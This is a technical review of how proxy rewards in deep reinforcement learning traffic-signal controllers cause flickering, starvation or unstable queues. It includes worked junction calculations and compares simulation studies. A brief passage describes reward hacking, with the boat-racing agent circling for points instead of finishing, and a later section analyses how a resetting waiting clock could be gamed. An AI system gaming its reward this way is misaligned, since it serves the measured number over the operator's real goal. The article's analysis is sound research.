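# Reward misspecification in deep reinforcement learning controllers: how short-sighted delay and queue rewards produce flickering or unstable policies

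## What a controller is rewarded for, and what flickering means

Reinforcement learning builds a controller by trial and error. A program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and shifts towards the actions that bring higher rewards. Deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network with several layers to do the learning, so the program can handle more situations than a table could list. Engineers have applied the method to traffic signals, automated vehicles, insulin pumps, and building heating and cooling.

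A designer chooses the number that a controller is rewarded for, and it is usually a convenient stand-in for the real goal. A city wants short journeys for everyone, but its signal controller is rewarded based on a count of stationary cars. Reward misspecification is the gap between the goal and the reward. One symptom in traffic signals is flickering, where the light changes so often that the changes themselves hold up traffic.

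### How the learning works

At each step the controller, which the technical literature calls an agent, receives a description of its surroundings (the state, sₜ) and picks an action (aₜ). The surroundings change and a number comes back, the reward rₜ₊₁. The rule that maps states to actions is the policy. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum of all future rewards with the later ones scaled down:

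Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + γ²rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives ten steps later keeps 90% of its weight at γ = 0.99 and 11% at γ = 0.8.

A deep Q-network learns an estimate, Q(s, a), of the return that follows from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. Genders and Razavi (2016), in *Using a Deep Reinforcement Learning Agent for Traffic Signal Control*, built an early signal controller of this type on the standard update:

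Q(sₜ, aₜ) ← Q(sₜ, aₜ) + α[rₜ₊₁ + γ max Q(sₜ₊₁, a) − Q(sₜ, aₜ)]

The bracketed term is the difference between the old estimate and a better-informed one, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves. During training, the controller sometimes acts at random to find out what happens. After training, it takes the action with the highest Q.

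Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) belongs to a different family, the policy-gradient methods, in which the network outputs a probability for each action. After a batch of experience, PPO raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected and lowers the probability of those that turned out worse, and it limits how much each update can change the policy. Wei, Zheng and colleagues (2019) point out in *A Survey on Traffic Signal Control Methods* that methods that estimate values need a separate estimate for every action, so they suit a small set of actions, whereas policy-gradient methods can also set a continuous quantity.

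### Proxy reward and true objective

The true objective is what the operator wants from the controller, whether or not anyone can measure it. The proxy reward is the measurable number that training maximises instead. Reward hacking is behaviour that raises the proxy reward but lowers the true objective. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a familiar example from a boat-racing game, in which the learner circled a lagoon hitting the same three targets instead of finishing the course, and scored on average 20% more than human players.

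We need a baseline to say that reward hacking "lowers" the true objective. *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* (Laidlaw, 2025) defines hacking relative to a reference range of behaviour. Optimising the proxy counts as hacking when it takes the system outside that range and lowers the true objective. For a traffic signal, the natural reference is the timing plan the city already runs.

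Controlling real equipment differs from playing a game in three ways. First, the boat game came with a score, but an engineer has to choose the reward for a traffic signal, often from a menu. Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation*, which covers a set of ready-made training environments, lists four rewards for its traffic junction, with the change in waiting time as the default. Second, an extra turn of the wheel in a video game does little harm, whereas a signal loses seconds at every change and a motor or valve wears. Third, the results affect people. OpenAI could call the circling boat harmless and amusing, but a signal that never gives a side street a green light leaves drivers waiting.

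### A junction with two phases

A phase is a set of traffic movements that have green together. *Momentum Based Reward Design for Low Emission Traffic Signal Control* (Mundane, Manoharan and Singh, 2026) describes a deep Q-network trained to control a junction with two phases, north–south and east–west, in SUMO, a simulator that moves each vehicle separately. The controller receives the current phase, a flag for whether the minimum green has passed, and the density and queue length of each lane. Every 5 seconds it picks one of the two phases. If it picks the current phase, the green continues; otherwise, the simulator inserts 2 seconds of yellow before the change. Each green lasts between 5 and 50 seconds.

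Real signal changes take longer. The US Federal Highway Administration's (FHWA) *Traffic Signal Timing Manual*, since replaced by a second edition, cites national guidance that a yellow should last about 3 to 6 seconds. Many junctions then hold every conflicting movement at red for a moment longer, and practitioners who use a standard value for this set it between half a second and 2 seconds. For an approach at 30 miles per hour to a 70-foot-wide junction on a 4% downgrade, the manual calculates 5.6 seconds for the whole change. The controller cannot shorten this time because, as FHWA's *Yellow Change Intervals* explains, drivers may be unable to stop safely if the yellow is too short. A simulated junction with a 2-second yellow therefore loses less time per switch than most real junctions would, and probably underestimates any harm from frequent switching.

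FHWA gives typical minimum greens for through traffic from 2 seconds on a local street to 15 on a fast main road, and links greens that end sooner than drivers expect to rear-end crashes. Where pedestrians cross without a push button, the green has to cover the walk signal and the time to clear the road. For a 60-foot crossing, the manual's figures give about 24 seconds, with 7 to step off the kerb and 17 to cross at 3.5 feet per second, so a 5-second minimum allows only for vehicles.

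Teaching material from the University of Idaho defines effective green as the part of the green that traffic uses, since drivers take a moment to react and accelerate at the start and begin to stop before the end. Lost time is the seconds at each change when no queue discharges. A junction loses this time at every change, however short the green, so frequent changes reduce the number of vehicles it can pass.

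### The usual rewards

Wei and colleagues explain why travel time seldom works as a reward, even though shorter journeys are the goal. It depends on much besides the signal, such as how fast a vehicle travels on an open road. It is also unknown until the trip ends, and by then the controllers at several junctions have each made many decisions. *HumanLight* (2023), on a signal controller that favours shared vehicles, attributes the field's reliance on surrogate measures to this late feedback.

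A trip that never ends has no travel time, which can also distort comparisons between trained controllers. Koohy, Stein and colleagues found in *Reward Function Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* that SUMO leaves unfinished trips out of its output, so a controller that strands vehicles can look better than one that gets them through slowly.

Researchers therefore use quantities that sensors or a simulator can supply after every action.

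| Reward | Formula | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting time | rₜ = −wₜ | Total time that vehicles at the junction have spent waiting |
| Queue length | rₜ = −qₜ | Number of vehicles standing still |
| Change in waiting time | rₜ = wₜ₋₁ − wₜ | Positive if waiting has fallen since the last decision |
| Pressure | rₜ = −Pₜ | Imbalance between incoming and outgoing lanes |
| Mean speed | rₜ = (1/M) Σ vᵢ | Average speed of the M vehicles near the junction |

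Queue length is the most common reward. Zhang, Nassir and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centric Traffic Signal Control for Equity*, reviewed 44 papers on controlling several junctions at once and found that about a quarter used queue length alone. Only two of the 44 gave any weight to pedestrians.

A good argument for rewarding short queues is that a vehicle standing still for one second adds one vehicle-second of delay, so the queue summed over every second of the day is the total time vehicles spend standing. Wei and colleagues go further and treat minimising queue length as equivalent to minimising total travel time. This equivalence can hold only if the sum covers the whole network and the whole period, and a controller that discounts the future and counts only the queues on its own approaches meets neither condition.

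Many researchers count a vehicle as waiting when its speed falls below 0.1 metres per second, but they disagree about when to start measuring its waiting time. Some start when the vehicle enters the network. *Traffic Light Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) starts at the latest stop, so the waiting time resets to zero whenever the vehicle moves. If a driver waits 90 seconds and then creeps forward one car's length, those 90 seconds are no longer counted. A controller could in principle earn reward by moving queues forward slightly without clearing them.

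Pressure comes from a hand-written control rule that gives green to the phase with the greatest surplus of vehicles on its incoming lanes over its outgoing ones. In *CVLight* (2021) the measure is

P = |Σ (n_in/c_in − n_out/c_out)|

where n is the number of vehicles in a lane, c the number the lane can hold, and the sum runs over the movements that the signal controls. *AttendLight* (2020) adopts a similar measure on the strength of an earlier result that minimising pressure is equivalent to minimising average travel time. The equivalence must depend on outgoing roads that drain freely. If every lane into and out of the junction is full, each term in the sum is zero, and the formula gives a complete jam the best possible score.

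Mean speed is the only reward in the table that credits movement instead of penalising delay. The "momentum" reward of Mundane and colleagues multiplies each vehicle's speed by its mass, but in their main experiment every mass is 1, so the reward is mean speed. Other designers use a weighted sum of several measures. Wei and colleagues object that nobody has a principled way to choose the weights and that small changes to them can produce very different results.

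The two waiting-time rewards look like rivals, and in one respect they are not. Start from a waiting time of w₀ and add up the discounted changes over a long run. Each wₜ appears twice, once as a loss and once, a step later and slightly discounted, as a gain. What is left is

G₀ = w₀ − (1 − γ)(w₁ + γw₂ + γ²w₃ + …)

The bracket is the discounted total that −wₜ penalises. So for any γ below 1, the two rewards rank policies in the same order, provided that both define waiting time the same way and it does not grow faster than the discount shrinks it. If two networks trained on these rewards behave differently, the reason is not that the rewards have different optimal policies.

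Diagnosing a badly behaved controller means distinguishing between three problems that can cause the same flickering at the same junction but need different fixes. The reward may have the wrong optimum, in which case better learning would only make service worse. The reward may have a sound optimum but be hard to learn from, because it is noisy or awkwardly scaled. Or the learner may not look far enough ahead.

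### Flickering, starvation and unstable queues

Flickering means changing phase, or any other control output, so often that the changes do more harm than good. How often is too often depends on traffic, so a change every 20 seconds may be sensible on a quiet night but harmful at rush hour. Mundane and colleagues blame delay and queue rewards for flickering, and add that it breaks up platoons (groups of vehicles travelling together), causing stop-and-go driving that burns more fuel and raises the risk of collision. Their experiment does not settle whether these rewards cause flickering, because they measured waiting, queues, throughput, travel time and carbon dioxide but not the number of phase changes.

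Starvation is the opposite failure, in which the controller holds one phase and some vehicles never get served. A queue reward gives only weak protection because it sums waiting time across vehicles, so one car held for 300 seconds counts the same as thirty cars held for 10 seconds each. Designers often prevent starvation with a hard constraint. *CVLight* imposes a maximum green of 40 seconds to stop its controller from keeping one phase for a long time. Ordinary signals have a similar cap, which FHWA describes as a limit on the delay to every other movement.

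Here, a queue is unstable when vehicles arrive faster than the controller serves them, so it keeps growing for as long as the demand lasts. Flickering can cause this by wasting green time on signal changes, and starvation can cause it by withholding green time from the queue. Researchers also call a policy unstable when it switches erratically or when repeated training runs give very different results.

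### What "myopic" can mean

Critics often call delay and queue rewards myopic, or short-sighted. The criticism can be about the discount factor, what the reward measures, or how much road it covers.

*Assessment of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning Traffic Signal Control* (Cabrejas Egea, Howell et al., 2020) simulated a real junction in Greater Manchester with a discount factor of γ = 0.8 and let the controller extend a green by 0.6 seconds at a time. A common rule of thumb puts a learner's horizon at 1/(1 − γ) steps, which here is five steps, or 3 seconds of extended green. Many signals take longer than that to change. A change of phase also counts as one step but lasts longer, so the horizon in seconds grows whenever the controller switches. Mundane and colleagues used γ = 0.99 and 5-second steps, for a horizon of 100 steps or 500 seconds, so the discount factor is very unlikely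 to be what made their delay-based controllers short-sighted.

A measure can be short-sighted when it records only the present moment. The current queue, for example, leaves out a platoon that will arrive in ten seconds. This does less harm if the learner has a long horizon, because it adds up many such measurements and the platoon will appear in later ones if it has to stop. The harm is greater when something that matters is missing from every measurement, as the driver's 90 seconds of waiting are when the waiting clock restarts.

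The measure may also cover only part of the road network. If it covers only a junction's own approaches, the controller improves its reward by sending vehicles on, even into a road that is already full, and no discount factor will make it account for a queue that the reward does not include. Pressure includes the outgoing lanes, but Cabrejas Egea and colleagues left it out of their comparison because it requires data from both sides of the junction. Neighbouring junctions also affect learning. Koohy and colleagues, who tested rewards on a simulated network based on Ingolstadt in Germany, point out that when each junction learns separately, every change in one policy alters the traffic that reaches the next junction, and a reward that does well at a single junction may fail in the network.

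## What calculation shows: when a short-sighted reward switches too often, and when too rarely

Part of the case against delay and queue rewards is simple enough to check by hand. *Adaptive Traffic Signal Control Using Deep Reinforcement Learning with Noise Injection* (2026) attributes the gap between simulated and practical signal controllers to reward formulations that do not address phase instability. Whether a particular reward leads to too many signal changes depends on how fast vehicles arrive, how fast they leave and how much time each change wastes. Even a very simple model of a junction includes all three.

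An invented junction has two approaches, north–south and east–west. On each approach, 0.2 vehicles arrive per second, and queued vehicles leave at 0.5 per second when the light is green. Every 5 seconds the controller either keeps the current green or switches it to the other approach. Each switch takes 4 seconds, during which no vehicles leave. Traffic flows evenly and in fractions of a vehicle, which keeps the arithmetic exact but leaves out random arrivals.

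### The shortest cycle that copes

Call the time from the start of one north–south green to the start of the next the cycle, C. Each cycle contains two changes and loses 8 seconds, so a fraction 1 − 8/C remains for moving traffic. Each approach needs green for 0.2/0.5 = 40% of the time to discharge what arrives, and together they need 80%. The queues stay bounded only if

0.8 ≤ 1 − 8/C, which means C ≥ 40 seconds.

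A standard engineering formula gives the same answer. Zheng, Zang and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnosing Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, write it as

C = K·t_L / (1 − V_c·h/3600)

where K is the number of phases, t_L the time lost per phase, V_c the hourly traffic on the busiest lane of each phase added together, and h the seconds between departures. With K = 2, t_L = 4, V_c = 1,440 and h = 2, the result is 8/0.2 = 40 seconds.

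The junction receives 1,440 vehicles an hour. The number it can pass depends heavily on how often the signal changes.

| Cycle | Changes per hour | Vehicles it can pass per hour | Effect on the queues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 720 | 360 | Grow by 1,080 an hour |
| 20 s | 360 | 1,080 | Grow by 360 an hour |
| 30 s | 240 | 1,320 | Grow by 120 an hour |
| 40 s | 180 | 1,440 | Just hold |
| 60 s | 120 | 1,560 | Clear, with 120 to spare |
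| 120 s | 60 | 1,680 | Clear, with 240 to spare |

A 40-second cycle has no spare capacity, so random arrivals would make the queues grow, and a real signal needs a longer cycle. But longer cycles also increase the average wait. If an approach goes R seconds without usable green in each cycle of C seconds, and its queue clears every time, the average wait at these flows is R²/(1.2C). This gives 12 seconds per vehicle for the 40-second cycle, 16 for the 60-second cycle and 28 for the 120-second cycle. The best signal therefore uses the shortest cycle that leaves enough spare capacity to handle random arrivals.

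### Serving the longer queue

A natural rule is to give green to the longer queue at each decision and keep the current phase if the queues tie. If both queues are long and equal and north–south has the green, the tie keeps it green for 5 seconds and 2.5 vehicles leave. East–west is now longer, so the signal changes, and only half a vehicle leaves in that 5-second step. East–west is still longer, so it keeps its green and 2.5 vehicles leave. North–south is now longer, so the signal changes back and another half vehicle leaves.

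This pattern repeats every 20 seconds. In that time 6 vehicles leave and 8 arrive, so the queues grow by 360 vehicles an hour. A fixed 60-second cycle that does not respond to the queues would keep up with demand, since it can pass 13 vehicles on each approach for every 12 that arrive.

The rule switches too often because it reacts only to the difference between the queues. Two queues of 500 vehicles trigger changes as often as two queues of 20, so the signal doesn't switch less often to clear a backlog. The rule can keep up with traffic only if fewer than 0.15 vehicles a second arrive on each approach. It would do even worse if ties triggered a change, because the signal would then change at every decision and pass 2 vehicles in 20 seconds.

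Researchers who study data networks call this rule max-weight. At every moment it serves the queue with the largest product of length and service rate. Çelik (2012), in *Scheduling Algorithms for Throughput Maximization in Time-Varying Networks with Reconfiguration Delays*, credits it to Tassiulas and Ephremides, who proved that it is throughput-optimal, meaning that it keeps the queues bounded whenever any rule could. The rule doesn't require the data's arrival rates, but the proof assumes that switching takes no time.

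Çelik, Borst and colleagues (2016), in *Dynamic scheduling with reconfiguration delays*, proved that max-weight can lose this guarantee when switching takes time. In their example, one server handles two queues. In each time slot, a packet joins each queue with probability p and the server can send one packet, but changing queues takes one slot. A good rule can handle any p below 0.5. Under max-weight, once the queues have been equal in length, they never differ by more than 3 packets, so the server makes real progress in at most four slots between changes. The total queue shrinks by at most 4(1 − 2p)/(1 − p + p²) packets on average between changes, and the slot lost to the next change adds an average of 2p. When p exceeds 0.42049, the lost slot adds more packets than the server had cleared, and both queues grow without limit. Max-weight therefore fails on at least the top 16% of the load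 that the server could carry.

Switching less often as the queues get longer solves this problem. Çelik's thesis describes rules that choose a queue by max-weight and then stay with it for a period that grows with the total queue length, for example as that length raised to the power 0.7. The share of time lost to switching then shrinks towards zero under heavy load. The period has to grow more slowly than the total queue length, because a choice that was right at the start gets steadily worse as the chosen queue empties.

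*Heavy Traffic Queue Length Behavior in Switches with Reconfiguration Delay* (2017) instead uses a threshold, so the server changes only when the best alternative beats the current choice by a margin that grows with the queues. A fixed margin is enough to show the effect at the invented junction. If the other queue must lead by more than three vehicles, the cycle lengthens from 20 seconds to 50 and the junction can pass 1,512 vehicles an hour, just above the 1,440 that arrive. Heavier traffic would exceed that capacity, which is why the paper's margin grows.

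Çelik also simulated two queues with a delay of 20 slots at each change. Plain max-weight quickly became unstable as arrivals rose. Holding each choice for a fixed 30 slots became unstable at about 0.2 packets per slot in each queue. Longer fixed periods carried more traffic but made packets wait longer when traffic was light. Periods that grew with the queue avoided both problems. *Delay-Optimal Scheduling for Queueing Systems with Switching Overhead* (2017) notes that the choice of power does not affect stability but can greatly affect delay, and that the best power differs from case to case. *Dynamic Server Allocation Under Stochastic Switchover on Time-Varying Links* (2026) proposes such a rule for switching delays that vary at random.

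Max-pressure, the hand-written rule from which the pressure reward comes, is the traffic version of max-weight. At a single junction with empty exits, pressure equals the incoming queue, so max-pressure is the longer-queue rule and fails in the same way. *TransferLight* (Schmidt, Dreyer and colleagues, 2024) gives two conditions for max-pressure to be stable: queues do not physically expand, and the network can serve the average demand. Neither condition accounts for lost time. *Lyapunov Function based adaptive network signal control with deep reinforcement learning* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2022) likewise derives its stability bound from a queue equation with no term for lost time, although its simulator imposes a 5-second gap at every signal change.

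None of this proves that a learner trained on queues or pressure will flicker. The max-weight rule has no term for lost time, but a learner's training data includes its effect, since vehicles fail to leave after a signal change.

### Minimising the next queue

A reinforcement learner with a queue reward and a discount factor of 0 chooses whichever action gives the smaller total queue 5 seconds later, taking the lost time into account. If the green approach has a queue, keeping the green releases 2.5 vehicles and changing releases 0.5, so the controller keeps it. Once that queue has cleared, keeping the green lets through the one vehicle that arrives in those 5 seconds, and changing still releases only 0.5, so the controller never changes. The queue on the red approach grows by 720 vehicles an hour for as long as demand lasts.

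So with one of the rewards that critics blame for flickering, the most short-sighted learner possible switches too rarely and starves half the traffic. Zheng and colleagues ran a related test by setting the discount factor of their queue-rewarded controller to 0. Travel times became significantly longer, but the result does not show whether the signal changed too often or too rarely.

The choice of congestion measure matters as much as how far ahead the controller looks. Ma and colleagues compare two measures, the sum of the queues and the sum of their squares, by finding which phase reduces each one fastest. The plain sum falls fastest under the phase that releases the most vehicles, however long the other queues are. They call this view myopic because it leaves out later effects and neighbouring junctions. Reducing the sum of squares fastest means weighting each movement's flow by the queue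 it leaves minus the queue it joins, as max-pressure does.

At the invented junction, a controller that minimises the squared queues one step ahead behaves very differently from one that minimises the plain sum. Let A be the queue on green and B the queue on red. Keeping the green leads to A − 1.5 and B + 1, and changing leads to A + 1 and B + 0.5. Changing gives the smaller sum of squares when

B > 5A − 2.

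Without lost time, the condition would be B > A, the longer-queue rule. With 4 seconds lost, B must be about five times as long as A. Starting from queues of 8 and 2 with the longer one on green, the signal goes through a few longer phases and then settles into a 40-second cycle. Although this controller looks only 5 seconds ahead, it neither flickers nor starves either queue.

A far-sighted controller that minimises the plain sum also does well here. Both approaches discharge at the same rate, so switching before a queue clears wastes 4 seconds and gains nothing. The sensible plan is to clear the green queue and then change, which again gives a 40-second cycle.

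| Controller | Does it count lost time? | Result at the invented junction |
|---|---|---|
| Serves the longer queue | No | Changes every 10 s; queues grow by 360 an hour |
| Minimises the total queue one step ahead | Yes | Never changes; one queue grows by 720 an hour |
| Minimises the squared queues one step ahead | Yes | Settles into a 40 s cycle; queues stay bounded |
| Clears the green queue, then changes | Yes | 40 s cycle; queues stay bounded |

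Clearing each queue before switching can keep the other approach at red for too long, even when the queue reward favors it. If an obstruction leaves 100 vehicles on one approach, clearing them takes 100/(0.5 − 0.2) = 333 seconds, so drivers on the other approach wait more than five minutes.

### How far ahead is far enough

Suppose the queue at the green light has just cleared and a long queue is waiting at the red. If the signal stays as it is, vehicles pass at the arrival rate of 0.2 per second. If it changes, no vehicles pass for 4 seconds, and then they pass at 0.5 per second. The same number of vehicles will have passed under either choice after T seconds, where 0.2T = 0.5(T − 4), so T is about 6.7 seconds.

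With a queue reward, switching takes longer to break even because the reward adds up the queue over time, including the early losses. The break-even condition becomes 0.1T² = 0.25(T − 4)², which gives T of about 11 seconds. A controller that looks further ahead than this gains by switching.

The 500-second horizon of Mundane and colleagues is far longer than that. *IntelliLight* (Wei, Zheng and colleagues, 2018) used a discount factor of 0.8 with 5-second steps, which gives a horizon of 25 seconds. If the reward is based on the queue at the end of each step, any discount factor above 0.25 makes changing the signal worthwhile at this junction. The 3-second horizon of Cabrejas Egea and colleagues is shorter than both break-even times, though it lengthens whenever the signal changes.

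When the reward counts the time lost in switching the signal, a learner that discounts too heavily gives that loss full weight but undervalues the later benefit. A low discount factor therefore pushes the learner towards holding the green too long, so it is a poor explanation for flickering.

### When queue length stands for travel time

If the learner does look far enough ahead, a queue reward has a respectable argument behind it. Zheng and colleagues consider N vehicles, the first of which arrives at time 0 and the last of which leaves at time τ. The queue added up from 0 to τ is the total time they all spend standing, and each vehicle also needs a fixed time to drive the approach at free-flow speed, which is the road length l divided by the speed μ. The average travel time is then

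T̄ = τq̄/N + l/μ

where q̄ is the average total queue. They conclude that minimising the average queue also minimises average travel time.

The argument sets the discount factor to 1 and follows a fixed set of vehicles through one junction. It also treats τ, the moment the last vehicle leaves, as a constant, although a bad signal makes it later. Suppose one controller clears 40 vehicles in 300 seconds with 600 vehicle-seconds of waiting, and another takes 500 seconds with 800. The second has a lower average queue, 1.6 vehicles against 2, but its drivers wait an average of 20 seconds instead of 15. The equivalence therefore holds for the sum of the queue over the whole period but can fail for the average. A learner that adds up rewards until the junction is empty avoids this problem, but comparing controllers by average queue may favour the one with longer waits.

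The formula also assumes that a vehicle is either standing still or driving at free-flow speed, so time spent braking, creeping or pulling away does not count. A signal that flickers keeps vehicles creeping, so some of the delay it causes is not counted in the queue. The size of the error depends on how much of the delay occurs while vehicles are moving.

### One formula for waiting time, two objectives

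Rewarding reductions in waiting time ranks policies the same way as penalizing waiting time itself, at any discount factor γ from 0 up to but not including 1, provided both rewards use the same definition of waiting time w. This is because the discounted reductions add up to a constant minus (1 − γ) times the discounted waiting. (The change reward equals −(1 − γ)wₜ₊₁ plus a potential-based shaping term, which adds reward without changing which policy is best.) The change reward therefore gives the controller no more incentive to chase quick gains than the waiting penalty does. At γ = 1 the waiting term vanishes, and the return over a finite run depends only on the first and last values of w.

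The two rewards do differ in scale. *Large-Scale Traffic Signal Control by a Nash Deep Q-network Approach* (2023) combines the change reward with γ = 0.99, so a given improvement in waiting changes the return by a hundredth of what it would under −wₜ. The rewards at single steps still vary widely as groups of vehicles leave. One version may be harder for a network to learn from, even though both have the same best policy.

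A larger difference is in how researchers define w. *Quantifying the Impact of Non-Stationarity in Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control* (2020) adds up the waiting time of vehicles still on the approaches, counted from when each one entered. When a vehicle leaves, its whole waiting time drops out of the sum, and the controller receives a reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Light Control in Vehicular Networks* (2018) counts every vehicle seen since the start, including those that have left. That total can never fall, so the reward is never positive. Genders and Razavi use the change in cumulative delay as their reward and expect it to be sometimes positive and sometimes negative.

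The same formula has a different objective under each of these two definitions. If w includes vehicles that have left, its change is the new waiting since the last decision, and the reward is a queue reward. If w covers only vehicles still present, a vehicle that waits d seconds and then leaves adds 1 + 2 + … + d to the running total, or about d²/2, so long waits count far more than short ones. One driver held for 300 seconds contributes about 45,000, while thirty drivers held for 10 seconds each contribute about 1,500 in total. A queue reward would penalize the two cases equally. The definition therefore determines how strongly the reward discourages starvation, but readers cannot tell from the usual label, "change in waiting time", which one a controller uses.

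### Clocks that forget

A waiting clock that restarts whenever a vehicle moves, as in *IntelliLight*, changes the incentive again, this time in favour of flickering. Suppose the reward subtracts the clock's reading every second. A single 60-second wait adds a penalty of about 60²/2 = 1,800. If short greens break the same wait into six 10-second stretches, the penalty is about 6 × 10²/2 = 300. Splitting a wait into n equal parts divides the penalty by n without reducing the total time the driver waits.

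The effect is stronger for a whole queue. Ten cars that have each stood for 60 seconds have a total waiting time of 600 seconds. If a brief green lets two of them through and the other eight roll forward, the total drops to 0. If moving forward did not reset a car's waiting time, the total would drop only to 480. The reward in *IntelliLight* gives the total a weight of −0.25 and subtracts 5 for each change of phase. If waiting time is measured in seconds, as an example in the paper implies, the reset raises the reward at that step by 120, far more than the penalty for changing phase.

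In theory, this reward favours short greens that do not clear the queue, and a stronger learner would be more likely to find them. Neither *IntelliLight* nor *Traffic Light Control with Reinforcement Learning*, which uses the same kind of clock, reports a controller that exploits the reset. Both controllers are also subject to other influences, within or alongside the reward, and in *IntelliLight* the queue term still penalises the cars left behind.

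Designers may adopt the reset unintentionally because it is built into the SUMO simulator's waiting time. Jakob Erdmann explains in the sumo-user mailing list thread *WaintingTime* (2020) that this value returns to 0 whenever a vehicle starts moving. SUMO also provides an accumulated waiting time, which does not reset when a vehicle moves but covers only a recent window, 100 seconds by default. *How to calculate the sojourn time of à vehicle on a lane* (2022), another thread on the list, advises users to keep their own records if vehicles wait through more than one cycle.

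The 100-second window has the opposite bias. A stationary car's accumulated waiting time rises to 100 seconds and stays there, so a reward based on the change in waiting time gives no penalty for the last 200 seconds of a five-minute wait. The controller can still gain reward by letting the car go, but that gain stops growing after 100 seconds.

### Choices that look the same to the learner

A controller can also flicker because its reward does not penalize unnecessary switching. Wei and colleagues describe a junction where traffic comes only from the north and south, and only during the first 80 seconds of every 120. One policy gives that direction 80 seconds of green and then 40 of red. Another also gives it 80 seconds of green, but then changes the light every 10 seconds until traffic returns. No vehicle waits under either policy, so a reward based on waiting is the same for both.

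They use the example to argue that researchers should inspect a controller's behaviour as well as its score. With the tie, whether a learner ends up with the restless policy depends on chance, such as the network's starting weights or the random actions it tried in training. Wei and colleagues' own reward breaks the tie with its penalty of 5 per change.

Near-ties are probably more common than exact ties. At the invented junction on its 40-second cycle, with a queue reward and γ = 0.99, the average queue is 4.8 vehicles, so the return is about −480. When the green queue clears, the best action is to change. Holding for one extra step adds roughly 55 vehicle-seconds of queueing over the next few minutes, which lowers the return by about 11. The two actions differ in value by about 2%, so a network that estimates each with an independent error of that size will often pick the wrong one. If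 the errors shift from one decision to the next, the signal may change and change back, losing 8 seconds. This switching would come from errors in learning, since the reward is sound in this case.

The network's design can produce the same symptom. Wei and colleagues compare two situations with identical traffic but opposite phases, so that the signal should change in one and not in the other. In earlier controllers the current phase was one input among many, and they argue that a network might give it too little weight and choose the same action in both situations. The signal would then either change at every decision or never change, as long as the traffic looked similar. They give each phase its own branch of the network and store training examples separately for each combination of phase and action.

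### What pressure leaves out

Pressure has a different weakness, because it counts vehicles without regard to where they are. Schmidt and colleagues prove that a movement's pressure stays the same when its vehicles shift along the lane. Suppose four cars stand at the north–south stop line, and five cars are 250 metres away on the east–west road, travelling at 14 metres a second. Max-pressure gives the green to east–west, although no car there can use it for another 18 seconds. The four standing cars could have cleared in about 13 seconds.

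A learner rewarded with pressure can avoid this mistake if it looks far enough ahead and its inputs include vehicle positions, since an unused green leads to worse pressure later. Lost information can slow learning without stopping it, because deep Q-networks and policy-gradient methods adjust the network's weights using sampled rewards and do not need the reward to have a slope with respect to vehicle positions. The stronger claim by Schmidt and colleagues, that the blind spots create flat regions in the reward where gradient-based training gets stuck, is therefore less convincing.

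*TransferLight* replaces the vehicle count with a sum of logarithms of each vehicle's distance from the junction, so that position matters most close to the stop line. But like the pressure formula in *CVLight*, its formula adds up all the movements before taking the absolute value, so a surplus on one movement can cancel a deficit on another. With ordinary pressure, for example, if one movement's incoming lane is 80% full and its exit lane 30% full, while the other's are 10% and 60% full, the differences are +0.5 and −0.5. These cancel, and the junction gets a perfect score despite a long queue at one of its lights. Ma and colleagues prevent this cancellation between phases by taking the absolute value separately for each phase.

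They also respond to the worry that equally long queues on every side could produce zero pressure, leaving the controller no incentive to clear the jam. They argue that this balance is usually brief because the next green disturbs it, and the controller then switches to another phase to increase its reward. That works only while the exits have room for the vehicles that the green releases.

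## Simulated intersections: experiments that compare reward functions

In a simulator, researchers can change the reward while keeping the junction and the learning method the same, then measure the effect on traffic. Several groups have done this, but they nearly always report how long vehicles waited and seldom how often the signal changed, so most of their evidence on flickering is indirect. Their experiments provide more evidence about starvation, and about rewards that describe the goal well but are hard to learn from.

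### The momentum reward against delay and queue rewards

Mundane and colleagues trained the same deep Q-network on four rewards at their two-phase junction. The network had two layers of 64 neurons, and the discount factor (0.99) and learning rate stayed the same. Each run lasted 1,000 seconds, or 200 decisions, with randomly generated traffic. They repeated every experiment with three random seeds and also tested two hand-written rules. The table gives the mean and the spread across seeds.

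| Controller | Waiting (s) | Queue (vehicles) | Vehicles served | Travel time (s) | CO₂ (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting-time reward | 320.1 ± 0.2 | 79.8 ± 0.0 | 381 ± 1 | 22.6 ± 0.2 | 28.4 ± 0.1 |
| Queue reward | 9.3 ± 3.6 | 13.6 ± 2.1 | 654 ± 5 | 49.5 ± 3.7 | 16.8 ± 1.0 |
| Change-in-waiting reward | 4.4 ± 0.5 | 13.6 ± 2.5 | 656 ± 9 | 47.8 ± 5.1 | 16.2 ± 1.8 |
| Speed ("momentum") reward | 16.7 ± 11.0 | 13.0 ± 2.6 | 664 ± 4 | 41.9 ± 1.2 | 14.3 ± 0.7 |
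| Max-pressure rule | 323.6 ± 77.5 | 58.1 ± 10.9 | 348 ± 201 | 26.5 ± 2.0 | 22.4 ± 0.4 |
| Longest-queue rule | 314.1 ± 95.5 | 64.4 ± 5.7 | 323 ± 196 | 35.7 ± 7.8 | 24.5 ± 1.6 |

The controller trained with the speed reward served the most vehicles and had the lowest carbon dioxide emissions. However, it served only about 1% more vehicles than the controllers trained with the queue and change-in-waiting rewards, and the difference in queues is well within the spread. The difference in emissions is larger, at 12% below the change-in-waiting reward, but three seeds are too few to confirm it. Vehicles also waited almost four times as long with the speed reward.

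Mundane and colleagues describe learning with the speed reward as more stable. This is true of vehicles served, travel time and emissions, but waiting time varied by 11 seconds between seeds with the speed reward and by only half a second with the change-in-waiting reward.

The study cites earlier papers for the claim that delay and queue rewards cause flickering. In its own simulations, the queue and change-in-waiting controllers served over 98% as many vehicles as the speed controller, so any flickering cannot have reduced capacity much at this level of traffic. It could still have caused extra stopping and starting, which would fit the higher emissions.

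The results for the hand-written rules are hard to interpret. Neither rule learns, so only the traffic differed between seeds, yet the number of vehicles served varied by about 200 around a mean of less than 350. Both rules ignore lost time and should struggle near capacity, but such poor results in some runs could also come from how the researchers programmed the rules.

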